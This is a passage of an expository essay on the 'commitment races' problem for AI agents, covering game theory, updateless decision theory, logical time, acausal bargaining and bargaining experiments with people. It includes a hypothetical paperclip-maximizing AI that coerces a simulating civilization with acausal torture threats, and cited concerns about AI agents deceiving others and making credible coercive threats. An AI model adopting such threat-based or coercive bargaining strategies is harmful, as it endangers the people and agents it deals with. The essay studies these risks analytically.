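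That version of the problem already includes premises 3 and 4 and involves the people building AI. It also met with a kind of doubt that has persisted since. Another alignment researcher replied that problems in decision theory were much less pressing than learning how to train an AI to do what people want, because failing at that seemed far more likely to kill us by default. He also thought there was a good chance that a better understanding of how to build AI for limited tasks would make such problems obsolete.

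### What Kokotajlo added

Kokotajlo credits Garrabrant, Dai and Abram Demski, another decision theorist, with having described the updateless version already. What he added in August 2019 was, first of all, a name. In *The Commitment Races problem* he also made the problem much more general. His narrow consequentialists need not be updateless or unable to communicate, and one of his examples is a board game. A friend announced that he was committing to make Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Among the people Kokotajlo plays with, this is normal and fun, but he suspects that most people would call it unsportsmanlike, or even bullying. (He did not give in.)

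Kokotajlo also changed the focus of the worry. Dai and Yudkowsky had mostly discussed what an ideally rational agent would do, and whether it would lose to a simpler one. Kokotajlo was more concerned with the agents that people might actually build, which could change their own code before they were wise enough to do it well. Like Parfit, he focused on the risk of a shared disaster. The discussions of 2009 and 2016 mostly did not, and the outcome they considered, in which an agent loses a bargain to a stupid winner, leaves that agent worse off but is not a disaster for everyone.

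Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, said that commitment races occur only between agents that in some sense act like idiots when they meet an opponent that seems committed. Dai doubted that there was a good solution even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others who had tried seemed to have got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was some basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing what a solution would have to look like.

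Kokotajlo ended up between them. He expects truly rational agents to handle commitments better than people do, but he is not confident that the first very capable AI systems will be truly rational. Even if those systems handle commitments only as well as people do, he thinks by far the most likely outcome is some squabbling, perhaps a few fights, and eventually a stable government. He still called the remaining risk unacceptably high and made it one of his main priorities.

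Another reader said they knew of several groups of real people who had ended up punishing each other indefinitely because they followed slightly different principles. Some of them had been trying to apply ideas from this field. The anecdotes lack names and details, but they resemble premise 5 more closely than anything in the 12-euro bargaining experiment does.

### Uptake since 2019

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent suffering on a vast scale, has done the most with the argument. It lists Kokotajlo's post among its own research. In April 2026 it published a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agenda links to Kokotajlo's post, as do at least five other forum posts from February to May 2026, including one on the long-term risks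 of ideological fanaticism.

Opinion on the forums has not settled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* appeared on 12 April 2025. Its author was less certain a day later, and by 16 April had found the possible flaw described above. This left the more modest claim that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

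Researchers who study how AI systems interact have taken up parts of the argument. Dafoe and colleagues treat commitment mainly as a way to solve cooperation problems, and distinguish *unilateral* devices, which one agent can use alone, from *multilateral* ones, which take effect only when several parties consent. A commitment race needs unilateral devices, such as throwing out a steering wheel or rewriting one's own code. If a commitment binds nobody until everyone has agreed to it, no agent can commit before the others, and two such commitments are much less likely to clash by accident. Dafoe and colleagues think that most conditional commitment devices in society may be multilateral.

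*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, applies premise 2 to everyday life. An assistant that can commit credibly is more likely to get its user's way, possibly at other people's expense. If Rita commits through her assistant, she may narrow Robert's options enough for this to count as coercion, unless he bypasses the assistant altogether. The report does not treat commitment as bad in itself. A firm that uses AI to reach the market before its rivals also gains by committing first, and the public may benefit. Robert's ability to bypass the assistant matters too, because someone who can walk away from a negotiation has much less to fear from whoever committed first.

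The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* deals with more serious threats. According to the report, AI agents may inspire little trust by default, because they can deceive others and their owners can easily create or delete them. Binding commitments are a natural remedy, but they would also help criminals. A ransomware attack works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. Because the promise makes the threat more profitable, a commitment device limited to promises would not be safe either. The report also raises the concern that AI control of weapons could make coercion more common by allowing credible threats with complicated conditions.

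Their example of a commitment that merely turned out to be unwise is the restaurant chain Red Lobster's offer of endless shrimp, which has been blamed for the chain's bankruptcy. This is a mild case of premise 4, because the chain could still end the offer.

Both are long research reports rather than peer-reviewed journal articles, and they deal most directly with the power of commitment and its use in threats. Economists have studied that power for decades, along with the pressure to act before a rival does. The complete argument, in which capable agents cut their own thinking short and lock in a disaster, has been developed mostly in forum posts and their comments. Many of the sharpest objections are there too, and few have been turned into theorems or experiments.

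## When learning about another's commitment makes an agent worse off

An agent that decides alone and reasons well can't expect to lose by getting free information. Suppose one of a driver's two roads home is flooded, and she can phone ahead to ask which. If she phones and then takes the road she would have taken anyway, she does no worse than if she hadn't phoned. She will switch roads only if the answer makes her expect to do better that way. This assumes that phoning doesn't affect the roads.

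In a game, other players may act differently because they know what an agent will learn. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, a driver A who knows that B is watching can throw out the steering wheel. B sees this, swerves and gets 1. If A knows that B is not watching, throwing out the wheel gains A nothing, so they play the ordinary game and B can expect about 2.83. Being able to see therefore leaves B worse off by 1.83. B can't avoid this loss by deciding to ignore the missing wheel, because driving straight would then cause a crash, and A knows that B would rather swerve.

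B is worse off because A knows that B can see A's choice. Suppose instead that B secretly sees what A does before choosing, while A believes that B sees nothing. A then plays as in the ordinary game and goes straight one time in twelve. B swerves that time and goes straight the other eleven, for an average payoff of (11 × 4 + 1)/12, or 3.75.

| What B sees | What A believes B sees | B's average |
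|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 2.83 |
| A's choice | Nothing | 3.75 |
| A's choice | A's choice | 1 |

So the same information is worth about 0.92 to B as a secret and costs B twice that if A knows about it.

### Responding well or keeping leverage

Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of updateless agents, argued in 2024 that this trade-off is basic to any agent that learns and deals with others. If B lets its action depend on A's, B can always choose the best response and never crashes, but A gains a way to control what B does. B can prevent this by ignoring A's action, but it will then sometimes do something terrible that checking A's action would have prevented.

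A driver who always responds to what the other has done never gets less than 1. One who always goes straight gets 4 against drivers who respond and −10 against drivers like himself. Soto compares always going straight to betting everything on one's early beliefs. Gamblers who stake only part of their money on each bet tend to last longer than those who always maximize their expected winnings, and agents that respond may outlast agents that don't for the same reason. But they might also lose most of what they have to others who exploit them. Soto does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

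An agent can lose in this way even if nobody threatens it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying only costs you $100. An agent that acts on what it has seen will refuse, so if the prediction is accurate, it gets nothing on tails.

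Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on. An agent can know a fact without acting on it, but the same problem arises when it decides which facts to use, because that decision either depends on those facts or does not.

Suppose B watches A and plans to decide later whether to take a missing steering wheel into account. Once the wheel is gone, B gets 1 by taking it into account and −10 by disregarding it, so B takes it into account. A can foresee this, so A throws out the wheel. Now suppose B has decided in advance to disregard a missing wheel. A can no longer gain by throwing it out, but B made that decision without knowing whether A had already done so. Although B can see A, it is therefore in the same position as a driver who committed without looking.

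Agents can partly avoid this problem. A driver who wants to avoid pedestrians without seeing the other driver's steering wheel could have a passenger call out only the pedestrians. More generally, Soto grants that an agent could have both benefits if it knew exactly where a fact would help it and where it would do harm, because it could then bind itself to use the fact only where it helps. But agents rarely know which situations they will meet, how a fact will bear on those situations, or even which facts they are in a position to learn.

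Yudkowsky objected to describing an updateless agent as afraid to learn. On his view, such an agent can learn anything because it reacts to each piece of news as its past self would have wanted. A rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless someone else is punishing it for knowing things, to their own detriment. Soto replied that the frightened agent was partly a caricature. An agent has to decide whether its *actions* should depend on the information, and Soto knows of no rule for deciding this that works whatever the agent's starting beliefs. Two agents with different beliefs might therefore adopt policies that clash.

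They disagree less than it first seems. As Yudkowsky says, an agent that can commit in advance to how it will respond doesn't need to avoid learning about another's commitment. But it must still choose which of the things it might learn will affect its actions, and it may choose badly if it chooses early.

### Refusing to look

One reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 post thought it overlooked a simpler point, that an agent can make another's commitment useless by refusing to learn about it. In Chicken, a driver can do this by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to throw out their steering wheel. They then play the ordinary game, which is better for both than the version where each could commit.

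The reader also suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, so that a blindfolded driver could still avoid some crashes. Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. If I swerve unless I hear a beep, you can win by holding your course. The reader answered that going without the scanner helps you only if I know you don't have one. That seems right, but it means the drivers are again trying to show each other what they can't respond to, which was the original problem.

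Kokotajlo's more general reply was that a blindfold is itself much like a commitment. Whoever puts it on has decided to act on their existing beliefs, in the hope that others will notice and adapt. In the Chicken example, suppose A has already thrown out the wheel when B, who thinks A still has it, puts on the blindfold. Without the blindfold, B would swerve and get 1. With it, B keeps to its strategy for the ordinary game, so it goes straight and crashes one time in twelve, and its average payoff is 11/12 − 10/12, or about 0.08.

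Like a missing steering wheel, a blindfold deters the other driver only if that driver sees it in time, which a driver who is already blindfolded cannot do. If B wears a blindfold and A does not, B cannot see A's commitments but A can still see B's, so B can throw out its own wheel and get 4. If both drivers reason this way, each puts on a blindfold and throws out the wheel, expecting the other to be watching, and they crash.

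An agent that refuses to learn about any commitments also misses helpful promises, such as the one made by the driver who needs to cross several lanes in Dafoe and colleagues' example. Refusing to look would probably work best if both sides agreed to do it and could check that the other had complied, but agents who can arrange that could perhaps also agree not to bind themselves against yielding.

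### When the view is poor

Most agents can see each other's commitments, but only imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error in what the second player sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, illustrate the reasoning with a small game. A leader chooses to be tough or mild, and a follower then yields or stands firm. The leader's payoff is listed first.

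| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is tough** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is mild** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader gets more by being mild than by being tough, whatever the follower does. If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader will therefore be mild, the follower will stand firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the choice clearly, the leader does better by being tough, because the follower then yields and the leader gets 4.80.

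Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader is tough, it will treat a report of mildness as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader can get 6.40 by being mild, so it won't be tough. If the follower is certain that the leader is mild, it will stand firm whatever the report, and the leader may as well be mild. So in the only equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, the leader is mild and does no better than if the follower couldn't see its choice.

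van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed how much this depends on leaving out random choices. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium very close to the one with a perfect view. In the example, the leader is tough 99% of the time. A report of mildness is then as likely to be an error as to be true, and the follower, who has no reason to prefer either response, yields to it about 49% of the time. That is just enough to stop the leader from gaining by being mild more often. The leader averages about 4.78, almost the full 4.80.

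Theorists have not settled which of these equilibria to expect. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2000) modelled many ways in which players might adapt over time. Almost all of these processes could lead to an outcome where the leader has no advantage, and often that was the only possible outcome. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that a small cost of observing the leader's move can also remove the value of commitment, because a follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check. But that value returns if the players are less than fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studied contests in which the follower can pay for a more or less precise view, and found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

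Huck and Müller tried the game on students in Berlin. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the report on the outside would be true. Twenty pairs played five rounds with 1% noise and another twenty played five with 10%, and no one faced the same opponent twice. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders were tough in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a further session of ten rounds it rose from 3 out of 11 to 9. Followers mostly believed the report, and leaders learned to take advantage of this. In all the noisy sessions together, followers stood firm against a report of toughness in only 16 of 212 cases.

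In theory, noise matters less in Chicken than in Huck and Müller's game. With noise, the equilibria without random choice are the same as when neither player can see the other's move, and Chicken has two. In one, A goes straight and B swerves. In the other, A swerves and B goes straight whatever it thinks it has seen. A can therefore still win, but is no longer guaranteed to.

But B would need to be very confident beforehand to ignore what it saw. Suppose B's view is right 99% of the time, A will swerve if it still has its wheel, and B sees the wheel fly out of the window. B should drive on only if it still puts the chance that the wheel is gone below 1/12, which means it must have put that chance below about one in 1,100 before looking. So a slightly unreliable view does little to protect B from being forced to swerve, unless B was already nearly certain that A would keep its wheel. If B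 was nearly certain but wrong, it will crash into A even though it saw correctly that A had thrown the wheel away.

### People who choose not to know

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, ran the clearest experimental test of whether people see the value of not looking. In their experiment, 254 people in Copenhagen played versions of a game in which two players each demand part of 100 points. If the demands total 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Player A demands first. In the main version, player B first decided whether she would see A's demand before making her own, and A learned what she had decided.

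If both players care only about money, B should refuse to look at A's demand. If she looks, A can demand 99, because her best response is to ask for the one point left. If she doesn't look, they have to guess each other's demands, and the obvious guess is half each.

The share of B players who refused to look rose from under 40% in the first round to more than 85% in the last of the 15 rounds. Those who refused earned an average of 46.3 points, and those who looked earned 31.2. The A players averaged about 46 points whether or not B looked, because B players who hadn't looked nearly always settled on half each, while those who had seen a greedy demand often spoiled the deal on purpose.

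In another version, A knew that B had chosen whether to look, but not what B had chosen. Refusing to look could therefore no longer influence A, and only about 18% of B players refused. They averaged 21.4 points, against 33.7 for those who looked. As in Chicken, ignorance helped B only when A knew about it.

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, studied a different kind of ignorance. They give the example of two people about to collide on a crowded street. The one staring at the ground keeps walking, and the one who notices steps aside. In their experiment, with 592 participants in Cologne, a proposer offered one of two divisions of money, and a responder either accepted it or left both with nothing. The proposer always preferred the first division, which gave him €6. Chance determined whether that division was also better for the responder or left her with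 only €1, and she always knew which.

When the proposer also knew about the bad case, 11 of the 16 responders who faced it were willing to accept the lopsided offer. When the proposer could not know, 15 of 16 were willing. Proposers took advantage of this. Nine of 16 made the lopsided offer when they knew what it meant, and 15 of 16 made it when they did not.

In later versions, proposers could choose whether to find out, at no cost, and about three quarters tried to. Responders accepted the lopsided offer in 14 of 35 cases when the proposer had found out and in 7 of 12 when he had chosen not to, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider when attempts to find out failed half the time, so that responders could not tell whether a proposer's ignorance was deliberate. In that version, 21 of 31 responders accepted the offer when the proposer was ignorant and 8 of 20 when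 he knew, though even this evidence is modest. One proposer said he had stayed ignorant to have an excuse.

The two experiments have different implications for AI agents. An excuse works on people who care about intentions. A narrow consequentialist in the responder's place would accept €1 from anyone, because it is more than nothing, so the proposer would gain nothing by staying ignorant. Conrads and Irlenbusch's result might therefore disappear among the agents in Kokotajlo's argument. Poulsen and Roos's result should become stronger among them. Looking lowered their B players' payoffs by about 15 points on average, but against a purely self-interested opponent it should lower them by about 49.

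Even so, their game is much easier for the players than a commitment race. A computer truthfully told A whether B had looked, whereas an AI may find it hard to prove that it has *not* learned something. The players also had an obvious even split and several rounds in which to learn, as did those in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment.

### Studying bargaining before studying rivals

Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent might be more selective about what it stays ignorant of. It could keep learning about the world and about bargaining in general, but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents are likely to commit to until it has found and adopted a good way to bargain. He thinks things may mostly work out if agents are smart enough to do this before they accidentally learn too much about each other.

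The idea is attractive because an agent would need to stay ignorant only of what others could use against it, and could still learn about bargaining. In the timing game described earlier, rushing became catastrophic mainly when agents misjudged or overlooked the chance of a clash. An agent that had long studied how commitments go wrong would at least know that two of them can clash, even if it had deliberately learned nothing about the particular agent it was going to meet.

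But an agent may not be able to study the subject without learning about its rivals. Soto points out that an agent that thinks about even the basic incentives in a game learns something about how others will play it. If B works out that Chicken rewards whoever commits first, it has already learned that A may well have committed. The agent must also separate safe topics from unsafe ones early on, when it knows least about how to tell them apart. Soto thinks agents might discover whole areas of thought that are usually safe to explore, and that rules of thumb based on them could work very well, but he doesn't think we can count on it.

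Other agents may not wait, either. If A commits while B is still studying how to bargain, B will eventually learn that A can no longer back down. A benefits from its haste if B has adopted a policy of yielding to such opponents, but if B's policy is to hold firm, they end up in a conflict. Two patient agents have an easier time, since neither has tried to commit first. But they may have come to different conclusions, because they studied separately and each avoided learning what the other would consider a fair bargain.

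## Committing first in logical time

In most of the examples so far, an agent learns about another's commitment by seeing it, but an agent that reasons well enough may not need to. If A can work out what B will do, B's plan can influence A as much as a missing steering wheel would, even if B is far away or has not acted yet. Agents that act at the same moment, or that never meet, could therefore still be in a commitment race.

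### Which decision depends on which

*Logical time* is an informal ordering in which a decision comes after any other decision it depends on reasoning about, whatever their order on the clock. Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) gives an example from chess. A player considers moving her bishop, plays out the rest of the game in her head and sees that she would lose within a few moves, so she leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move comes later in logical time than the imagined game because it depends on how that game ended.

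If A forecasts B's decision and acts on the forecast, A's decision comes later in logical time, even if A acts on Monday and B on Tuesday. Being later helps an agent predict others accurately, but in Chicken it would rather be earlier, so that the others have to adapt to it.

Demski also pictures a computer program that proves theorems in order of proof length, shortest first. A theorem's place in logical time is the point at which the program proves it. A predictor that starts from stronger axioms than an agent can find a shorter proof of the same fact, so it may reach a conclusion about the agent's choice before the agent does. The agent may then mistake the prediction for a fact it can't influence, although the prediction depends on its choice.

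Demski offers logical time only as an aid to intuition, warns readers not to take it too seriously, and does not want anyone to define it formally. The idea helps describe a race between distant agents, but it can't show that such a race will happen.

It also suggests a way out. An agent can forecast a game by looking at simpler versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Demski argues that this makes even a single game like a repeated one whose earlier rounds take place in thought. Agents could reward and punish each other for what they do in those rounds, and so cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. But the folk theorem also applies, so almost any outcome is possible, including very bad ones. An agent might also use the imagined rounds of Chicken to find out whether going straight every time teaches the other driver to swerve.

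### The demand game against a predictor

Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, described a game in 2011 that shows how being earlier in logical time can help a player. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose a person plays against a computer that can predict exactly what he will write. He can't simulate the computer, but he has heard how well it predicts. He reasons that if he writes 9, the computer will foresee this and write 1, because a dollar is better than nothing. So he writes 9 and gets $9.

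| The person writes | The computer's best response | The person gets | The computer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 if the computer writes 0, otherwise nothing | Nothing |

He stops at 9 because if he demanded 10, the computer would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. It doesn't matter who writes first. He would still get $9 if the computer sealed its number in an envelope the day before, because that number depends on a forecast of his.

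One LessWrong reader objected that the person also predicts the computer, since he correctly expects it to write 1. But the person only needs to know the general rule that the computer will take whatever he leaves, while the computer has to predict what he in particular will write.

The result depends on the computer predicting the person's number correctly, treating it as settled, and choosing whatever pays best against it. The person must also know all this, and both must be playing only for the money from this one game. If the computer couldn't predict his number, they would have to guess each other's, and the obvious guess would be 5 each, as it was for the players in Poulsen and Roos's experiment who refused to look. If he didn't know that the computer could predict his number, writing 9 would be reckless. And if he knew that the computer would write 5 whatever it predicted, his best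 choice would be to write 5 too.

The forecast doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose the computer reads his number correctly with probability *a* and otherwise assumes that he wrote 5. Writing 9 then gets him 9*a* dollars on average, and writing 5 gets him 5. He does better by writing 9 if *a* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

The person in this game is one of Dai's "stupid winners" from the 2009 exchange. The outcome bothers people because the computer lost even though it could do everything the person could, and more. It lost because its choice depended on what it had learned about him, and he knew that it would.

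### Choosing a policy before learning anything

An agent could try to avoid this by being updateless, which means keeping to the policy that looked best at the start. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. Dai set out the first version of updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). For each response it could give, his agent estimates what would follow wherever that response has an effect, then picks the response with the best expected result. It does this without first updating its beliefs on what it observes.

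Dai's first example is *counterfactual mugging*, the coin-toss offer described earlier. Before the toss, a policy of paying $100 on heads to get $1,000 on tails has an expected value of $450. An updateless agent therefore pays even after it has seen the coin land heads. It does not treat the result as a reason to drop the policy.

As in the demand game, a fairly good prediction is enough. Judged in advance, paying is worth 500*a* − 50 dollars if the prediction is right with probability *a*. Refusing is worth 500(1 − *a*) dollars, because the person will sometimes wrongly expect you to pay. Paying is better when *a* is above 55%.

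An ordinary agent would also bind itself to pay if it had the chance before the toss. An updateless agent doesn't need the chance, because it always acts as it would have bound itself to act. Becoming updateless therefore amounts to making many commitments at once. A driver who throws out the steering wheel settles one action in one game, while an agent that adopts a policy settles its response to every coin toss, threat and offer it might meet. If it could observe any combination of just 20 yes-or-no facts, its policy would have to cover about a million situations.

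Such an agent can even resist threats that seem to have begun too early for it to prevent. Suppose a researcher secretly copies an AI's program. He has a computer virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he has taken the copy, but before he decides, the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. An agent that considers only what its action will cause would not bother, because the researcher is studying the old copy and no rewrite can change that. An agent of Dai's kind treats its decision as the copy's decision too, so it rewrites itself. The researcher predicts this from the copy and does not release the virus.

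The idea is harder to apply when the outcome depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose the person making the offer uses the trillionth digit of pi, so that you lose $100 if the digit is odd and gain $1,000 if it is even. Before you calculate the digit, the two cases seem equally likely, and a policy of paying is again worth $450. Afterwards, you know that one of the cases was never possible. If the digit is odd, an updateless agent has to pay $100 for the sake of a world in which the digit is even, which is mathematically impossible.

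An agent learns by thinking, so if it wants to choose its policy before it learns anything, it has to choose before it has thought much. Demski notes that *logical induction*, the best existing theory of uncertainty about mathematics, guarantees almost nothing about an agent's beliefs after only a short time. He wants an updateless agent's early beliefs to be good enough for it to recognize how poor they are, so that it doesn't settle on a policy too soon. Nobody has found a way to ensure this. Dai, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists the extension of commitment races into logical time among the field's open problems, and adds that it is unclear how to make even the most obvious form of updatelessness about logical facts work.

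### The most uninformed decision

An updateless agent does well against agents that respond to what they learn. If it commits to going straight in Chicken, they will swerve, and if it commits to ignoring threats, they will see no point in making any. Demski describes such an agent as wanting the option of moving first in every game. In principle, this option never hurts, because the agent can still choose to postpone its decision.

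If two updateless agents meet, each wants to fix its policy first, so that the other has to take it as given. Each also wants to know how the other would respond to every policy it might choose, but it can't let what it finds out change its mind. Choosing a policy is harder than choosing a single action because a policy has many more parts, and each agent has to do it faster and more simply than the other. Demski calls the result a race to make "the most uninformed decision". He compares it to two people writing down their decisions at the same moment without peeking, which is a poor way to coordinate.

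Others think updatelessness should prevent such races. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 post argued that an updateless agent can in effect travel back in logical time, so it doesn't have to make commitments while it is young and foolish. When someone threatens it, it can work out what it would have committed to if it had considered such a threat beforehand with its current intelligence, and then do that. Yudkowsky similarly holds that an updateless agent never needs to fear information. If every agent worked this way, none would have to rush, since each could act later as though it had committed in time.

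Kokotajlo replied that everything depends on how much the imagined earlier self knows. If it knows that threats like this one are common, it may decide to give in, which makes the agent easy to bully. If it knows too little, it may choose something that looks stupid in retrospect. He had seen several proposals for how much it should know, but as far as he could remember, none had worked.

In Chicken, agents' starting beliefs can determine which policy they choose. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose an updateless driver must choose between always going straight and a more patient policy, which is to swerve for anyone who has bound himself to go straight and play the ordinary game with everyone else. Suppose also that everyone who has not bound himself will swerve for a driver who has. A driver who starts out believing that 5% of other drivers have bound themselves expects 3.30 from always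 going straight and about 2.74 from the patient policy. If he starts out believing that 20% have, he expects 1.20 from always going straight and about 2.47 from the patient policy.

| Starting beliefs of the two drivers | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both 5% | Both always go straight | −10, −10 |
| 5% and 20% | The driver who believed 5% wins | 4, 1 |
| Both 20% | They play the ordinary game | 2.83, 2.83 on average |

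All of these drivers apply the updateless rule correctly. The only difference between the two who crash and the two who avoid a crash is what they believed at the start. Even if the two who crash learned about each other on the way, they would not swerve, because each had already considered the possibility of meeting someone like himself and judged it too unlikely to matter.

Updatelessness might therefore prevent a race between agents with similar and sensible starting beliefs, but it does not give them such beliefs. Demski points out that an updateless agent can cooperate with the selves it would have been if a coin had landed differently because they all start from the same beliefs, which strangers may not. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent agents will converge on the same degree of updatelessness.

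### Bargaining without contact

Kokotajlo and Dai both thought the race would be especially intense in acausal bargaining, where agents respond only to their models of each other. A story in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* shows how such bargaining is supposed to work. In 2050, a happy civilization with a friendly superintelligence simulates other ways its history could have gone. In some simulations, an AI that wants only paperclips has taken over the Earth. It guesses that somebody may be simulating it and tells them that it will one day be able to simulate them in turn, and will torture them if it finds that they haven't made enough paperclips. It adds that turning off the simulation won't help, because something like it will exist elsewhere in the universe. The civilization reads the AI's code, finds that it really would carry out the threat, and starts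 making paperclips.

The civilization and the distant AI never exchange messages. The civilization learns of the threat by modelling an agent that would make it, and the AI makes the threat because it predicts from its own model that such civilizations give in. Agents could trade in the same way. Each would make some of what the other values, after checking through a simulation that the other was doing the same.

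When agents can model each other's reasoning well, they can't bluff, and thinking about the other side becomes risky. Kokotajlo told one reader that thinking about acausal trade is in some sense already engaging in it. If A works out that B will demand nine tenths, A has in effect already received the demand. If A then concludes that it should accept the remaining tenth, B, who is modelling A, learns that the demand will work. An agent that foresees this has a reason to commit before thinking about the other side.

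Mistakes are also harder to correct. The same reader imagined a distant agent that simulates you for only 100 steps. If you realize at step 101 that your commitment was foolish and want to apologize, the other agent never finds out.

All of this assumes that agents can model each other well enough, which they may not be able to do. An agent may have almost no evidence about who exists in places it can't observe, let alone what they have committed to. For every imagined agent that would punish it for refusing a demand, it can imagine another that would punish it for giving in. An agent can also make itself harder to model. One commenter on Soto's essay pointed out that a choice based on a quantum random number is unpredictable even to an opponent with vastly more computing power. But this doesn't help an agent trying to win at Chicken, because it wants the other driver to be sure that it will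 go straight.

The reader who had suggested blindfolds for Chicken thought that either side could likewise decline to simulate the other, in which case no bargaining takes place unless both expect to gain from it. Kokotajlo answered that A can still model B if B declines to model A. That doesn't always help A, because a threat gains A nothing if B will never think about it. But B still has to act on some rough idea of what agents like A tend to want, and if that idea already inclines B to be generous, A can take advantage of it.

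Acausal bargaining may also never happen. One reader doubted that it is real, but admitted having no strong argument, and thought it was the main case in which threats between superintelligent agents would matter much. Kokotajlo replied that agents able to make commitments would still be under pressure to make them early. Without acausal bargaining, commitment races could still happen between agents that meet, but those agents could talk, inspect each other and perhaps correct mistakes in time.

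### When neither decision is first

In the demand game, the person's decision comes before the computer's, but if both players can predict each other, there may be no order. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explores this using *open-source games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Two decisions can then be related in four ways: neither depends on the other, A's depends on B's, B's depends on A's, or each depends on the other in a loop.

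If two programs each simulate the other to predict what it will do, both run forever. A program called FairBot avoids this by looking for a proof. In a prisoner's dilemma, FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of it, both would find the proof and cooperate, so the theorem applies.

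Something similar works in Chicken. Suppose each driver is a program that swerves if it can prove that the other will swerve, and otherwise goes straight. Two such drivers both swerve and get 3 each, which is more than they get in the ordinary game. Neither commits before the other, so neither has a first-mover advantage. A designer who knew the other driver was such a program would gain nothing by submitting one that always goes straight, because the two would crash.

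This is the most hopeful reply to the idea that prediction must lead to a race, but it works only for compatible programs. If a driver that always goes straight is already on the road, the program crashes into it and gets −10. A designer could add a rule to swerve for such drivers, but that would give others a reason to submit them.

Small differences between programs can also change the outcome. RaifBot, a mirror image of FairBot, defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two RaifBots defect against each other because each looks for a proof that the other will defect and finds one. When several outcomes would each be self-consistent, the designer has to choose which one the program tries to prove. In Chicken, A's designer might prefer the outcome in which B swerves, and B's designer the one in which A swerves. They would then have the same disagreement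 as before, but about what their programs should try to prove.

Demski leaves open whether logical time can run in a loop. A predictor that forecasts an agent without running the agent's whole computation always has some chance of being wrong, so the agent's actual decision adds a little information and comes slightly later than the forecast. Real agents with limited computing power might therefore have an order, though not always one they could agree on.

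### Committing before looking

The remedy in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is for agents to commit before they look at each other's commitments. Before it simulated anyone, the civilization in the story should therefore have bound itself never to give in to threats.

Two agents that do this may still make incompatible demands, so the proposal includes a way to limit the damage. In the author's example, two agents share a pie, and each commits, before looking, to taking 51% of it. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with *x* percent, where *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), so *x* is 47. Their demands overlapped by two points, and each gets three points less than an even split.

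The extra penalty discourages greedy demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70%, hoping the other wanted only 30%, and would still get 49% if the other wanted 51%. With the penalty, it gets only 28% in that case, and the other gets 9%.

If both agents follow the same rule and each demands *d* percent, where *d* is more than 50, each gets 200 − 3*d* percent. Two demands of 60% leave each agent with 20%, and two demands of two thirds leave nothing. The scheme therefore limits the loss from a small misjudgement but not from a large one. The author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large losses.

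A day after publication, the author gave the proposal a 75% chance of working. The remaining doubt was that agents might accidentally imagine each other too accurately before committing. The flaw found three days later concerned "rocks with ultimatums", agents so simple and rigid that nothing anyone does can influence them. The author had dismissed these because such an agent would either be too stupid to have any power or have been created by someone cleverer, who would be the real party to the bargain.

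But an agent would still do better to make an exception for any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. In the demand game, a computer with this policy would give way to a person who wrote 9 because it was his lucky number, but not to one who wrote 9 because he had heard that the computer would yield.

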